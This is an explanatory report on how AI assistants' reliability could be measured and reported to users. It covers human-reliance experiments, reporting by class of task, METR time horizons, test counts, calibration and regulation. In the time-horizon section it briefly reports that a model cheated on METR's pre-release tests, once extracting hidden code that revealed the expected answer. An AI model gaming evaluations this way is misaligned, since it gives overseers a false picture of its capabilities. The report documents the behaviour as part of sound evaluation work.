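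The payoffs may partly explain this. When Marvin was right 85 percent of the time, accepting its advice earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when it was always right. A player who avoided the risk by pressing the button therefore gave up very little. Bansal and colleagues also left out the lowest-scoring quarter of players, to exclude people who weren't trying, so an ordinary group might learn more slowly than these results suggest.

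An assistant's errors probably look more like the version that players failed to learn. It gets some tax questions right and some rewriting wrong, and an answer can change from right to wrong when the user rewords the question or asks it again. Players could also see the features that predicted Marvin's errors, and they found out after every round whether they had chosen well. Users of assistants often lack both advantages. Someone who asks whether a laptop is tax-deductible may wait a year to find out whether the answer was right, or never find out.

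There is still little evidence on how different patterns of error affect people. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few earlier studies had compared these patterns.

### Guessing from one answer to the next

Nobody can try an assistant on every request, so people generalise from the answers they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of these generalisations. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, which ranged from law and chemistry to tracking players as they swapped positions in a football match.

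For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The exceptions were partly predictable. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds. It scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simpler method that used only whether the model being judged had answered the earlier question correctly scored 0.60. BERT's predictions also suggested that people are more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer (46 percent) than after a right one (32 percent).

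These guesses often fail because models perform unevenly, even on similar questions. For example, Llama-2-70B correctly tracked the players in one football question but got a nearly identical question wrong. People who had seen the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

A better model can have a lower success rate in use if people overestimate what it can do. Vafa and colleagues give an example with two imaginary models. Both can do all arithmetic, and one can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose there are 100 arithmetic questions and 50 of each kind of calculus. People who use the weaker model only for arithmetic get all 100 answers right. If they assume that the stronger model can do all mathematics and ask it all 200 questions, they get 150 right, or 75 percent. The stronger model gives them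 50 more right answers but also 50 wrong ones, so whether they are worse off depends on how much harm the wrong answers do.

To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations fitted eight of them. If b is the chance of success that a person expects on a question, the score for that question is

- b, if the model answers correctly
- α(1 − b), if the model answers wrongly

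α is the weight on wrong answers, and someone with that weight should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). With α = 1, this means using it whenever success is more likely than failure. With α = 99, it means using it only when success is at least 99 percent likely. Vafa and colleagues added up the scores and divided by the highest possible total, so that a perfect fit would be 1.

| Model | Fit when people need 50% confidence | Fit when people need 99% confidence |
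|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.388 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

When mistakes had minor consequences, GPT-4 had the best fit of the eight models, but when the consequences were very serious, it had the worst. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people can become overconfident about larger models after seeing only a little of their work.

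The reversal is much smaller than the change in ranking suggests. With α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the wrong answers. On those questions, people put the chance of success at slightly over 60 percent for both Alpaca and GPT-4. The gap was only a point or two, which could be chance in a sample of 500 pairs of questions. Dividing by the highest possible total also largely removes GPT-4's advantage of making fewer mistakes, so someone using it could still run into fewer errors overall.

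The expectations in this comparison were BERT's estimates rather than participants' own answers. Participants saw only one answer before revising their estimate, and the language models tested are now several generations old. The experiment still shows that people generalise in fairly predictable ways and that language models don't always fail where people expect.

### What happens when people hear an accuracy figure

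*Misplaced Trust* (2020) reported that there was still no conclusive evidence on whether information about a model's performance is useful, or to whom. It was therefore unclear whether publishing an aid's reliability would help if people are slow to learn from experience where it fails.

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports the largest experiments on a single figure. For each of 40 real speed dates, online workers predicted whether a participant would want to see their partner again, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their own. After the first 20 dates, a screen showed them how many they and the model had each got right.

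The main experiment had 1,994 participants. Some saw no accuracy figure for the model, while others read that it had been 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent accurate on earlier data. Everyone saw the same predictions, and the model was right on 80 percent of the first 20 dates.

People followed the model more often if they were told it was 90 or 95 percent accurate. Those told 70 percent generally behaved like those given no figure. Before the feedback screen, the stated accuracy explained 6.1 percent of the variation in how often people switched to the model's prediction after disagreeing with it. After the screen, that fell to 1.4 percent. Paying people 10 cents for each correct prediction made no significant difference.

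Two more experiments varied the accuracy shown on the feedback screen. In one, with 757 people, the model's stated accuracy was 60 or 90 percent. The stated accuracy no longer made a significant difference once people saw that the model had been right only 55 percent of the time, but it still made one if they saw that the model had been right every time. In the other, with 1,042 people, the stated accuracy was 50 or 90 percent, and both the stated and the observed accuracy affected how often people followed the model.

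An exploratory analysis of the first two experiments suggested that people trusted the model more if it had beaten their own score, unless it had done much worse than its stated accuracy. This comparison is sensible because whether an aid helps depends a good deal on how well the person does without it.

But the feedback screen also showed a single figure. People did not find out which of the model's predictions were wrong, so they could not learn where it failed. A second number, measured on the kind of case in front of them, reduced the effect of the published one. An employer could give its staff a similar figure by scoring a sample of an assistant's answers to the staff's own requests. Without one, a user has only a general impression of how well the assistant has done.

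### Which figures to give

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) compared an overall figure with more specific ones. Sixty students steered with a joystick while looking for people hidden in drone photographs. An imperfect detector warned them of threats. To check the photographs, they had to leave the steering display, which lost them points.

Each student used two detectors, one 74 percent reliable and the other 90 percent. One group learned each detector's overall reliability. A second group learned each detector's predictive values, which are the share of its alerts that were correct and the share of its silences that were correct. A third group learned the share of threats each detector caught and the share of harmless scenes in which it stayed silent.

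| | Overall reliability | Predictive values | Shares of threats and harmless scenes it got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures for the weaker detector | 74% | 54% and 92% | 87% and 69% |
| How often students accepted its silence without checking | 47% | 84% | 38% |
| Total score out of 15 | 10.6 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| Figures for the better detector | 90% | 78% and 97% | 93% and 89% |
| How often students accepted its silence without checking | 80% | 91% | 60% |
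| Total score out of 15 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 11.4 |

The weaker detector was right 74 percent of the time overall but 92 percent of the time when it was silent, so students had little reason to check its silences. Students who knew only the overall figure still checked more than half of them, while those who had the predictive values usually did not check.

The difference in behaviour had little effect on performance. Students with the overall figure scored almost as well as those with the predictive values, and both groups did significantly better than students with the remaining pair of figures. This may be partly because students found steering boring and liked to check the photographs even when it wasn't worth it. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the detectors.

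Du and colleagues argue that the worst pair of figures didn't give students the information they needed. A student who hears an alert wants to know how likely a threat is. To work that out from the share of threats the detector catches, they would also need to know how common threats are, which nobody had told them. The overall figure is less precise than the predictive values but doesn't require that calculation.

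The result is encouraging for single figures, but every group received some kind of figure, so the experiment can't show whether students would have done worse with none. The students also had to practise calculating their figures until they got them right, which is much more preparation than most people have before reading a number on a company's website.

### Telling people where a model fails

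The speed-dating and drone experiments gave people figures without telling them which kinds of case the aid handled badly. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested the effect of giving people that information. They recruited 225 online workers to detect fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. For each task, one group worked alone and another had an AI described to them as 90 percent accurate. A third group had the same AI and the same figure, plus a short note whenever an item was of a kind the AI handled badly. For example, workers might be told that the model was 20 percent accurate for this type of item.

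The AI's answers were scripted so that everyone saw the same number of errors. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, 2 of 5 from one difficult kind and 1 of 5 from another. For birds, the difficult kinds were two similar wrens and two similar woodpeckers.

People who used the AI with the notes did significantly better than people working alone on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, where people were already about 90 percent accurate without help. People who used the AI with only the 90 percent figure were not significantly more accurate overall than people working alone on any task. The direct comparison between the two groups with AI was not significant for any task, so these results do not establish that the notes made the difference. With about 25 people in each group, only a fairly large difference would have been significant.

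The notes helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart without the AI, but those who had only the 90 percent figure tended to accept the AI's wrong answers and did significantly worse than people working alone, and the notes prevented this.

In the fake review task, the notes did not significantly help people with the items the notes described. With only two possible answers, if a model is right 20 percent of the time, choosing the opposite answer will be right 80 percent of the time. People working alone on this task were right only 56 percent of the time. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people who knew the AI was probably wrong did not know whether to override it. An instruction to choose the opposite answer might have worked better.

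Another problem is that the 90 percent figure was wrong for the items people saw, of which the AI got 22 of 30 right, or 73 percent. The notes therefore gave people both more detail and a more accurate picture, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. A correct overall figure might also have made people more cautious, although it would not have shown them that the AI had trouble with woodpeckers.

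The notes also did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they wanted to use it again. A company that relied on customer satisfaction surveys might therefore conclude that such notes have no effect.

### Would more detail overload people?

People may not read detailed figures, or may do worse if they try. Cabrera and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who saw more details about a model became worse at spotting its errors, and they warn that people who see constant alerts start to ignore them. They therefore kept their notes to one sentence and showed them on only 10 of the 30 items.

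There was no sign of overload at that level of detail. On reviews and birds, the people with notes became more accurate as they went along, which suggests they were learning to use the notes.

Du and colleagues' results also suggest that whether students could act on the figures without further calculation mattered more than how many figures they received. Two of the groups received two figures per detector. One did as well as the group with a single figure and the other did worse, so the number of figures can't explain the difference between them.

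Neither experiment gave people more than a pair of numbers or a few short notes. An assistant that handles thousands of kinds of request could need far more, and players' difficulty with Marvin's two-part rule suggests that people would not remember a long list of exceptions. But Cabrera and colleagues' participants didn't have to remember anything, because each note appeared beside the item it applied to. Limited memory is therefore a stronger objection to a long table that people read once than to a brief warning shown when they need it.

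### From narrow aids to assistants

All these experiments on telling people about reliability used narrow aids with a fixed set of possible answers. The speed-dating model predicted yes or no, the threat detector sounded an alarm or did not, and the bird AI chose from ten species. Researchers could sort the cases in advance and knew the right answer to each. The experiments do not show how someone would use a published figure, or a warning about tax questions, while asking an assistant for whatever came to mind.

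The earlier experiments with real assistants give some reason for caution. Participants in Bean and colleagues' medical experiment had little success in picking out the models' good suggestions. General instruction in getting better answers from an assistant may not teach people when to doubt those answers, since the Boston consultants who received instruction along with GPT-4 chose the right brand less often than those who had GPT-4 alone.

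Another approach is to spare people some of these judgments. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) considered selective automation in fact-checking, where the AI decides some cases alone and people decide the rest. Both the AI's decisions and human judgment were valuable, but once the cases were divided, also showing people the AI's predictions added almost nothing.

Fact-checking suits this approach because every case involves deciding whether a claim is true. An accountant could divide a stack of invoices in a similar way after testing the assistant on old ones. Someone who asks about a rash in the morning and a rental contract in the afternoon would find this much harder, because there may be no earlier cases to show which of the two the assistant can handle alone.

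## How could reliability be reported by class of task?

A short note beside each woodpecker helped people avoid mistakes that a 90 percent figure had not prevented. Before anyone can write such notes for an assistant, they have to group requests and measure a success rate for each group. Developers and researchers have proposed grouping requests by subject or user, by the abilities they call for, and by how long they would take a person.

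### By subject or by user

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, when most AI models did a single job. A model card is a short document that explains what a model is for and gives its results separately for different groups of people. One of their example cards, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, listed error rates for older and younger men and women, because a good overall rate could have hidden poor results for one of those groups.

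Breaking down results by group of people was enough for a smile detector, but language models also needed a breakdown by task. HELM, which Stanford University researchers released in 2022, tested 30 language models on 16 core sets of tasks, such as answering questions and summarising news. It measured accuracy and six other qualities, including calibration. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that HELM still mostly gives single values, as do the documents released with older models such as Claude 3 and GPT-4o.

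Developers now publish much longer documents, but they tend to divide results by benchmark or by hazard. Google's launch of Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 included a 19-row table comparing the model with its rivals. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026) counts Argon first in 13 rows, tied in one and behind in five. Google's separate safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), has sections on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse and on cybersecurity. These divisions suit a buyer comparing models or an official worried about weapons, but a bookkeeper would have to guess which benchmark, if any, resembled their work.

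Good benchmark results also don't guarantee that a model is good enough for a particular employer. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of staff at Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index. None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

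OpenAI came closer to reporting reliability by kind of work in *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how its researchers use coding agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). A manager at OpenAI could act on those two figures far more easily than on their average.

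For an accountancy firm, one line of a report by subject and user might look like this (the numbers are invented):

> Questions about deductible expenses, asked by shopkeepers: 71% correct (95% range 68–74%), from 900 requests to the October 2026 version.

The line specifies the users, the version and the amount of evidence, as Zhao's claims for specified users do. Shopkeepers can also look it up easily, because they know their occupation and that they are asking about expenses.

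Reliability can be reported for narrow classes of task within broader ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of a provider that wants a figure for its whole system, a programmer who wants one for coding, and a Python developer who wants one for coding in Python.

### By what the task demands

Questions on the same subject can differ enormously in difficulty, so Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, sort questions by what they demand. (Lexin Zhou also led the earlier research on models that fail at easy questions.)

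They use 18 scales. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover branches of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it requires. A list of ten easy sums takes no more mathematical skill than one, but it gives a model ten chances to make a mistake.

Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more", and a guide describes every level with three examples. In a well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 on the scale for understanding other people's minds and 0 on the scale for working with numbers.

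Rating thousands of questions by hand would be expensive, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the guide to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people checked its ratings by rating a sample themselves and then agreeing on levels. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the agreed levels.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that make no higher demand of another kind. This gives a report line such as:

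> Llama-3.1-405B, knowledge of natural science: 50% success at level 4.3, where no other demand is higher.

Few people would hand over work that an assistant fails at half the time, but the same curve also gives success rates at lower levels, and a published report could list them.

Unlike average accuracy, ability doesn't depend on the mix of questions. Llama-3.1-405B got 62 percent of the relevant science questions right. If testers had copied all the level 5 questions 500 times, its average would have fallen below 40 percent, but its ability would have stayed at 4.3.

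The harder test is whether the ratings can predict success on a new question. For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical program to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer correctly. They scored each program by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

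The program scored 0.84 on average for questions from tasks it had trained on, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks. Predicting with average accuracy alone scores 0.5, since every question gets the same chance of success. A language model trained on the text of the questions also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks but did much worse on new benchmarks. It took 300 hours of computing for each model it predicted, compared with four seconds for the small program.

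That is good evidence that demand ratings help predict where a model will fail. It is less certain that they would work as well today. The most capable of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and predictions for models that reason at length lost the most accuracy on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions in their collection, which was also text only and had only about 300 questions testing social understanding. Every question was also complete, whereas someone asking an assistant about a laptop may leave out the fact that makes the question difficult.

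### By how long the task takes a person

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, groups tasks by how long they take people. It pays skilled people to do each task, then has an AI agent try the same task six times. It fits a curve to show how the agent's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the human working time at which its fitted success rate is 50 percent, and its 80 percent horizon is the time at which that rate is 80 percent.

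METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's results for GPT-5, which would make this line:

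> GPT-5, software tasks: 50% success on tasks that take an expert 2 hours 17 minutes, and 80% on tasks that take 25 minutes.

Comparing both numbers shows how much shorter a task has to be before the agent becomes more dependable. If the same curve held for still shorter tasks, GPT-5 would succeed 90 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes and 99 percent of the time on tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the result.

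Horizons have grown so quickly that they have become difficult to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The range is wide because METR had few tasks that the newest models could not do. METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks and published new results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

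The most recent estimate of the 80 percent horizon, from Naam (2026) in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is 26.7 hours for the leading models on September 1, but Naam extrapolated it from Epoch AI's general index. Naam compares it with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work, in which the 80 percent horizon was only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

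Part of that gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam matched the models, the benchmark horizon was still 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also discusses the objection that some tasks employees give agents may be impossible, which would shorten the internal horizons. But METR would still expect the internal horizons to be shorter, because it has found that agents do worse on messy tasks. It also expects horizons for different kinds of paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

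OpenAI's agents completed only 46 percent of the research tasks that would take its staff two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Task length alone is therefore not enough to define a class, and a time horizon should always be reported with the kind of work it covers. The November update included tasks that require judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

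Human working time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily outside that range. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat range also makes GPT-5's extrapolated 9 minutes doubtful, because the model's success rate may be much the same at 9 minutes as at 25.

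The human times are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a consistent error in them as large as the usual difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, but would hardly change the rate of growth. Such an error would matter much more to a manager deciding whether to delegate a half-day job than to someone following the trend.

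Finally, the horizon depends on what counts as failure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR reported that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and scored cheating attempts.

### How many tests it would take

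Whichever grouping a developer chooses, it needs enough tests in each class. For a success rate p, the number of independent tests needed to estimate it to within a margin E, with 95 percent confidence, is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

For a rate of about 90 percent and a margin of 3 points, the number of tests needed per class is n = 3.84 × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.03², or about 385. A report with 20 classes would need about 7,700 tests. If a specialist took five minutes to mark each answer, that would take about 640 hours, or sixteen working weeks, and all of the work might have to be repeated for a new version of the assistant.

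Estimating the same rate less precisely, to within about 10 points, takes only 35 tests per class, or 700 for all 20. That would be enough to show that an assistant is good at rewriting and poor at tax, which may be all the bookkeeper needs.

Claims about rare failures require many more tests. Suppose an assistant passes 300 out of 300 tests. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, it would have about a 5 percent chance of doing this (0.99^300), so the tests support only a claim that it fails less than about 1 percent of the time. Supporting a limit of 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 tests without a failure in each class that needed such a claim.

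These numbers apply only if the test questions are independent. Evan Miller, in a 2024 paper for Anthropic that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues summarise, recommends a correction when they are not. Reading tests often have several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. If each passage has five questions and the results within a passage have a correlation of 0.3, the test needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2 times as many questions, or about 850 instead of 385.

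Miller also recommends giving competing models the same questions. Some questions are hard for every model, so comparing results question by question removes some of the random variation. This makes it easier to choose between two assistants, but helps less with estimating how often one of them fails.

Choosing questions more carefully can also reduce the number needed. Zhou and colleagues removed most of the questions that made the same demands as others and still got almost the same ability profiles. *Scales++* (2025) likewise uses demand ratings to select a small part of a benchmark to stand in for the whole.

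### Borrowing evidence from similar classes

Pooling can also reduce the number of tests needed, by counting results from similar classes as evidence about one another. The hierarchical model of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues does this, as does HiBayES, a statistical method from the UK's AI Security Institute.

The saving is larger when the classes are more alike. Suppose the classes in a group have success rates of around 90 percent, with a standard deviation of s between classes. If the group's average and spread are already well known, they provide as much information about each class as about 0.90 × 0.10 / s² extra tests would. The table shows how many tests each class would then need for a margin of 3 points.

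| Spread between classes (s) | Value of the group's results | Tests needed per class | Tests for 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 225 tests | 160 | 3,200 |
| 3 points | 100 tests | 285 | 5,700 |
| 5 points | 36 tests | 349 | 6,980 |
| 10 points | 9 tests | 376 | 7,520 |

Pooling more than halves the work if the classes are nearly identical, but saves almost none if their success rates typically differ by 10 points. Assistants' performance is so uneven that the bottom rows are probably more realistic, unless the classes are very closely related. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues pool only within a subject and treat subjects such as law and coding as independent.

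Pooling can also hide a weakness that a report by class should reveal. Suppose the developer assumes a spread of 2 points, but the assistant succeeds on only 60 percent of questions about inheritance tax. After 160 tests, the pooled estimate for that class would be (160 × 0.60 + 225 × 0.90) / 385, or 77.5 percent. A well-designed method would estimate the spread from the data, detect the class that differs and rely less on the group, but it would then need more tests.

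### Easy and hard requests in the same class

The main objection to reporting by class is that every class mixes easy requests with hard ones. METR's results for GPT-5 show that reliability can vary widely within a class even when all its tasks are about equally long. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success rate for the class was about 50 percent, but that figure described only some of the tasks well.

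A single figure for tax would likewise average results on routine and unusual questions. Smaller classes would reduce this problem but require many more tests. Dividing each of 20 subjects into three lengths and five levels of difficulty would produce 300 classes and require about 115,000 tests. Many of those classes would contain requests that hardly anyone makes.

Users may also not know which class their request belongs to. The subject is usually obvious, but the length of the task is harder to judge, because someone who can't program has little idea how long an expert would take to write a program. Hardly anyone could rate their own request on 18 scales. Software could do it for them, as GPT-4o did for the questions in Zhou and colleagues' collection, but it can rate only what the user has typed.

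A mixed class is less of a problem if a firm's staff ask the usual mixture of tax questions and the firm only wants to forecast how many answers will be right. Someone reading a single answer needs a more specific figure.

### A confidence figure for each answer

An assistant could give every answer a probability of being correct, so that users would not need to look up the figure for a class of task. These probabilities would need to be well calibrated, meaning that about 80 percent of the answers marked "80 percent" are right. They would also need good discrimination, meaning that right answers tend to get higher probabilities than wrong ones. An assistant that is right 80 percent of the time and marks every answer "80 percent" is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities do not help users decide which answers to check.

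A small model's stated confidence can be badly wrong. Karmakar and Chatterjee prompted five such models to state their confidence in their answers to hard ten-option exam questions. On average, each model's stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above its accuracy.

The researchers compared this with the probability the model internally assigned to its chosen option. They sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, so a perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

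| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error, internal probability | Calibration error, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 49.7 points | 78.3 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 31.5 points | 67.3 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 19.2 points | 60.8 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 8.5 points | 62.5 points |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 12.5 points | 70.7 points |

Llama-3.2-3B's internal probabilities were fairly well calibrated, even though its answers to users expressed near-certainty. But an internal probability is easy to interpret only when the model picks from a list. When a model writes a letter, the probability it assigns to the words doesn't measure how likely the letter is to be good.

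On the four easier tests, stated confidence was usually about as well calibrated as the internal probability, and sometimes better. Stated confidence was therefore least trustworthy on the harder tests, where users would need it most. With one wording of the instructions, Mistral-7B also gave a usable confidence figure for only 0.2 percent of film reviews.

These models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and larger ones do better. The Princeton reliability profile found that the stated confidence of leading companies' agents had come to match their success rates more closely. Even so, a developer would have to check calibration separately for each class, because confidence that is accurate on average could be too high for tax and too low for rewriting. Those checks bring back much of the testing work, since confirming that answers marked "90 percent" are right between 87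 and 93 percent of the time takes about 385 such answers in each class.

A separate program can supply the confidence figure instead of the assistant. Zhou and colleagues' small program predicts success from a question's demands, so it could warn a user before the assistant answers. Its calibration error was about 1 point on familiar tasks, 2 on new tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. That is far lower than the error in the small models' stated confidence, although the two were measured on different models and questions.

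The program distinguished right answers from wrong ones well enough to save some checking, but not to replace it. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and someone wants to catch 80 of the errors. If they chose answers at random, they would have to check 800. If the predicted probabilities for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a discrimination score of 0.84 would cut that to about 340. A score of 0.75, the program's average on new benchmarks, would cut it to about 490, and they would still miss 20 errors.

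### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires accuracy figures, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. These include AI for screening job applicants, marking exams and assessing people's credit. Under Article 15, a system must have a level of accuracy appropriate to its purpose, and the provider must state in the instructions for use what that level is and how it was measured. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. Neither article sets a numerical minimum.

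These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the latest start date to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

The Act avoids having to choose classes of task by tying accuracy to a system's intended purpose. A general assistant is not high-risk merely because someone could ask it to rank job applicants. But a company that turns one into a tool for ranking applicants becomes responsible for the tool and will have to declare how accurately it ranks them. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must document their test results for regulators, but they don't have to give users an accuracy figure for each kind of task.

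Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary. In its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), NIST asks organisations to show that a system is valid and reliable, and to document how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which they developed it. NIST published draft advice in January 2026 on testing language models with automated benchmarks.

A NIST report from February 2026, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes two meanings of an accuracy score. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on one fixed set of questions, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider range of questions the set represents. If a model gave the same answers every time to 385 questions and got 90 percent right, its benchmark accuracy would be exactly 90 percent. Its generalised accuracy would still be uncertain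 by about 3 points either way, even if the questions were a fair sample of what people ask.

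## When is a single figure good enough?

Reporting reliability for 20 classes of task can take thousands of marked answers, and someone who only wants to choose between two assistants may never look at most of the results. A single figure is quicker to read and usually cheaper to produce. For older warning aids, a single figure for overall reliability also predicted the benefit better than more specific measures did.

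### Choosing between models

Buyers and researchers often want a ranking, and a composite index provides one by combining many test results into one number. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, builds its Intelligence Index from nine tests in four equally weighted categories. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives these weights:

| Category | Tests |
|---|---|
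| Knowledge work | Business projects (15%), tasks across several office programs (5%), questions about long documents (5%) |
| Coding | Changes to open-source software (15%), command-line tasks (10%) |
| Science | Research tasks (15%), physics problems (10%) |
| General | Factual accuracy (10%), avoiding hallucination (5%), hard reasoning and knowledge questions (10%) |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index in mid-November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra second with about 62 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon (60) and Claude Opus 5.5 (59). GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, about the same as the older GPT-6 Astra, at roughly 15 percent of the cost per task. A single score helps a buyer notice that saving, which would be hard to spot in nine separate columns of results.

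But 62 points doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at 62 percent of requests. The business projects, for example, use Elo, a chess system that rates players by their results against one another. Artificial Analysis converts the rating to a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. It set the rating of GPT-5.5 (at medium reasoning) to 1,000, which gives a score of 25 percent, but GPT-5.5 didn't necessarily get a quarter of the work right.

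A composite can also hide a change that matters a lot to some users. The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models performed similarly on the overall index, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. With the current weights, that 41-point improvement would add only about 2 points to the index (0.05 × 41), though the bookkeeper might care about it more than about everything else in the index.

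The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a statistical model instead of fixed weights. Epoch AI's *Overview* says that it combines 41 benchmarks. Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model should score 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. Epoch AI estimates capabilities and difficulties together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks, including models released years apart.

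Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 166 in late October, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. According to Hong, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by November.

Epoch AI warns that an ECI value is meaningful only for comparing models. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 and 0.21. By the ECI formula, a model with an ECI of 166 should score about 84 percent on WeirdML and 99 percent on ARC-AGI.

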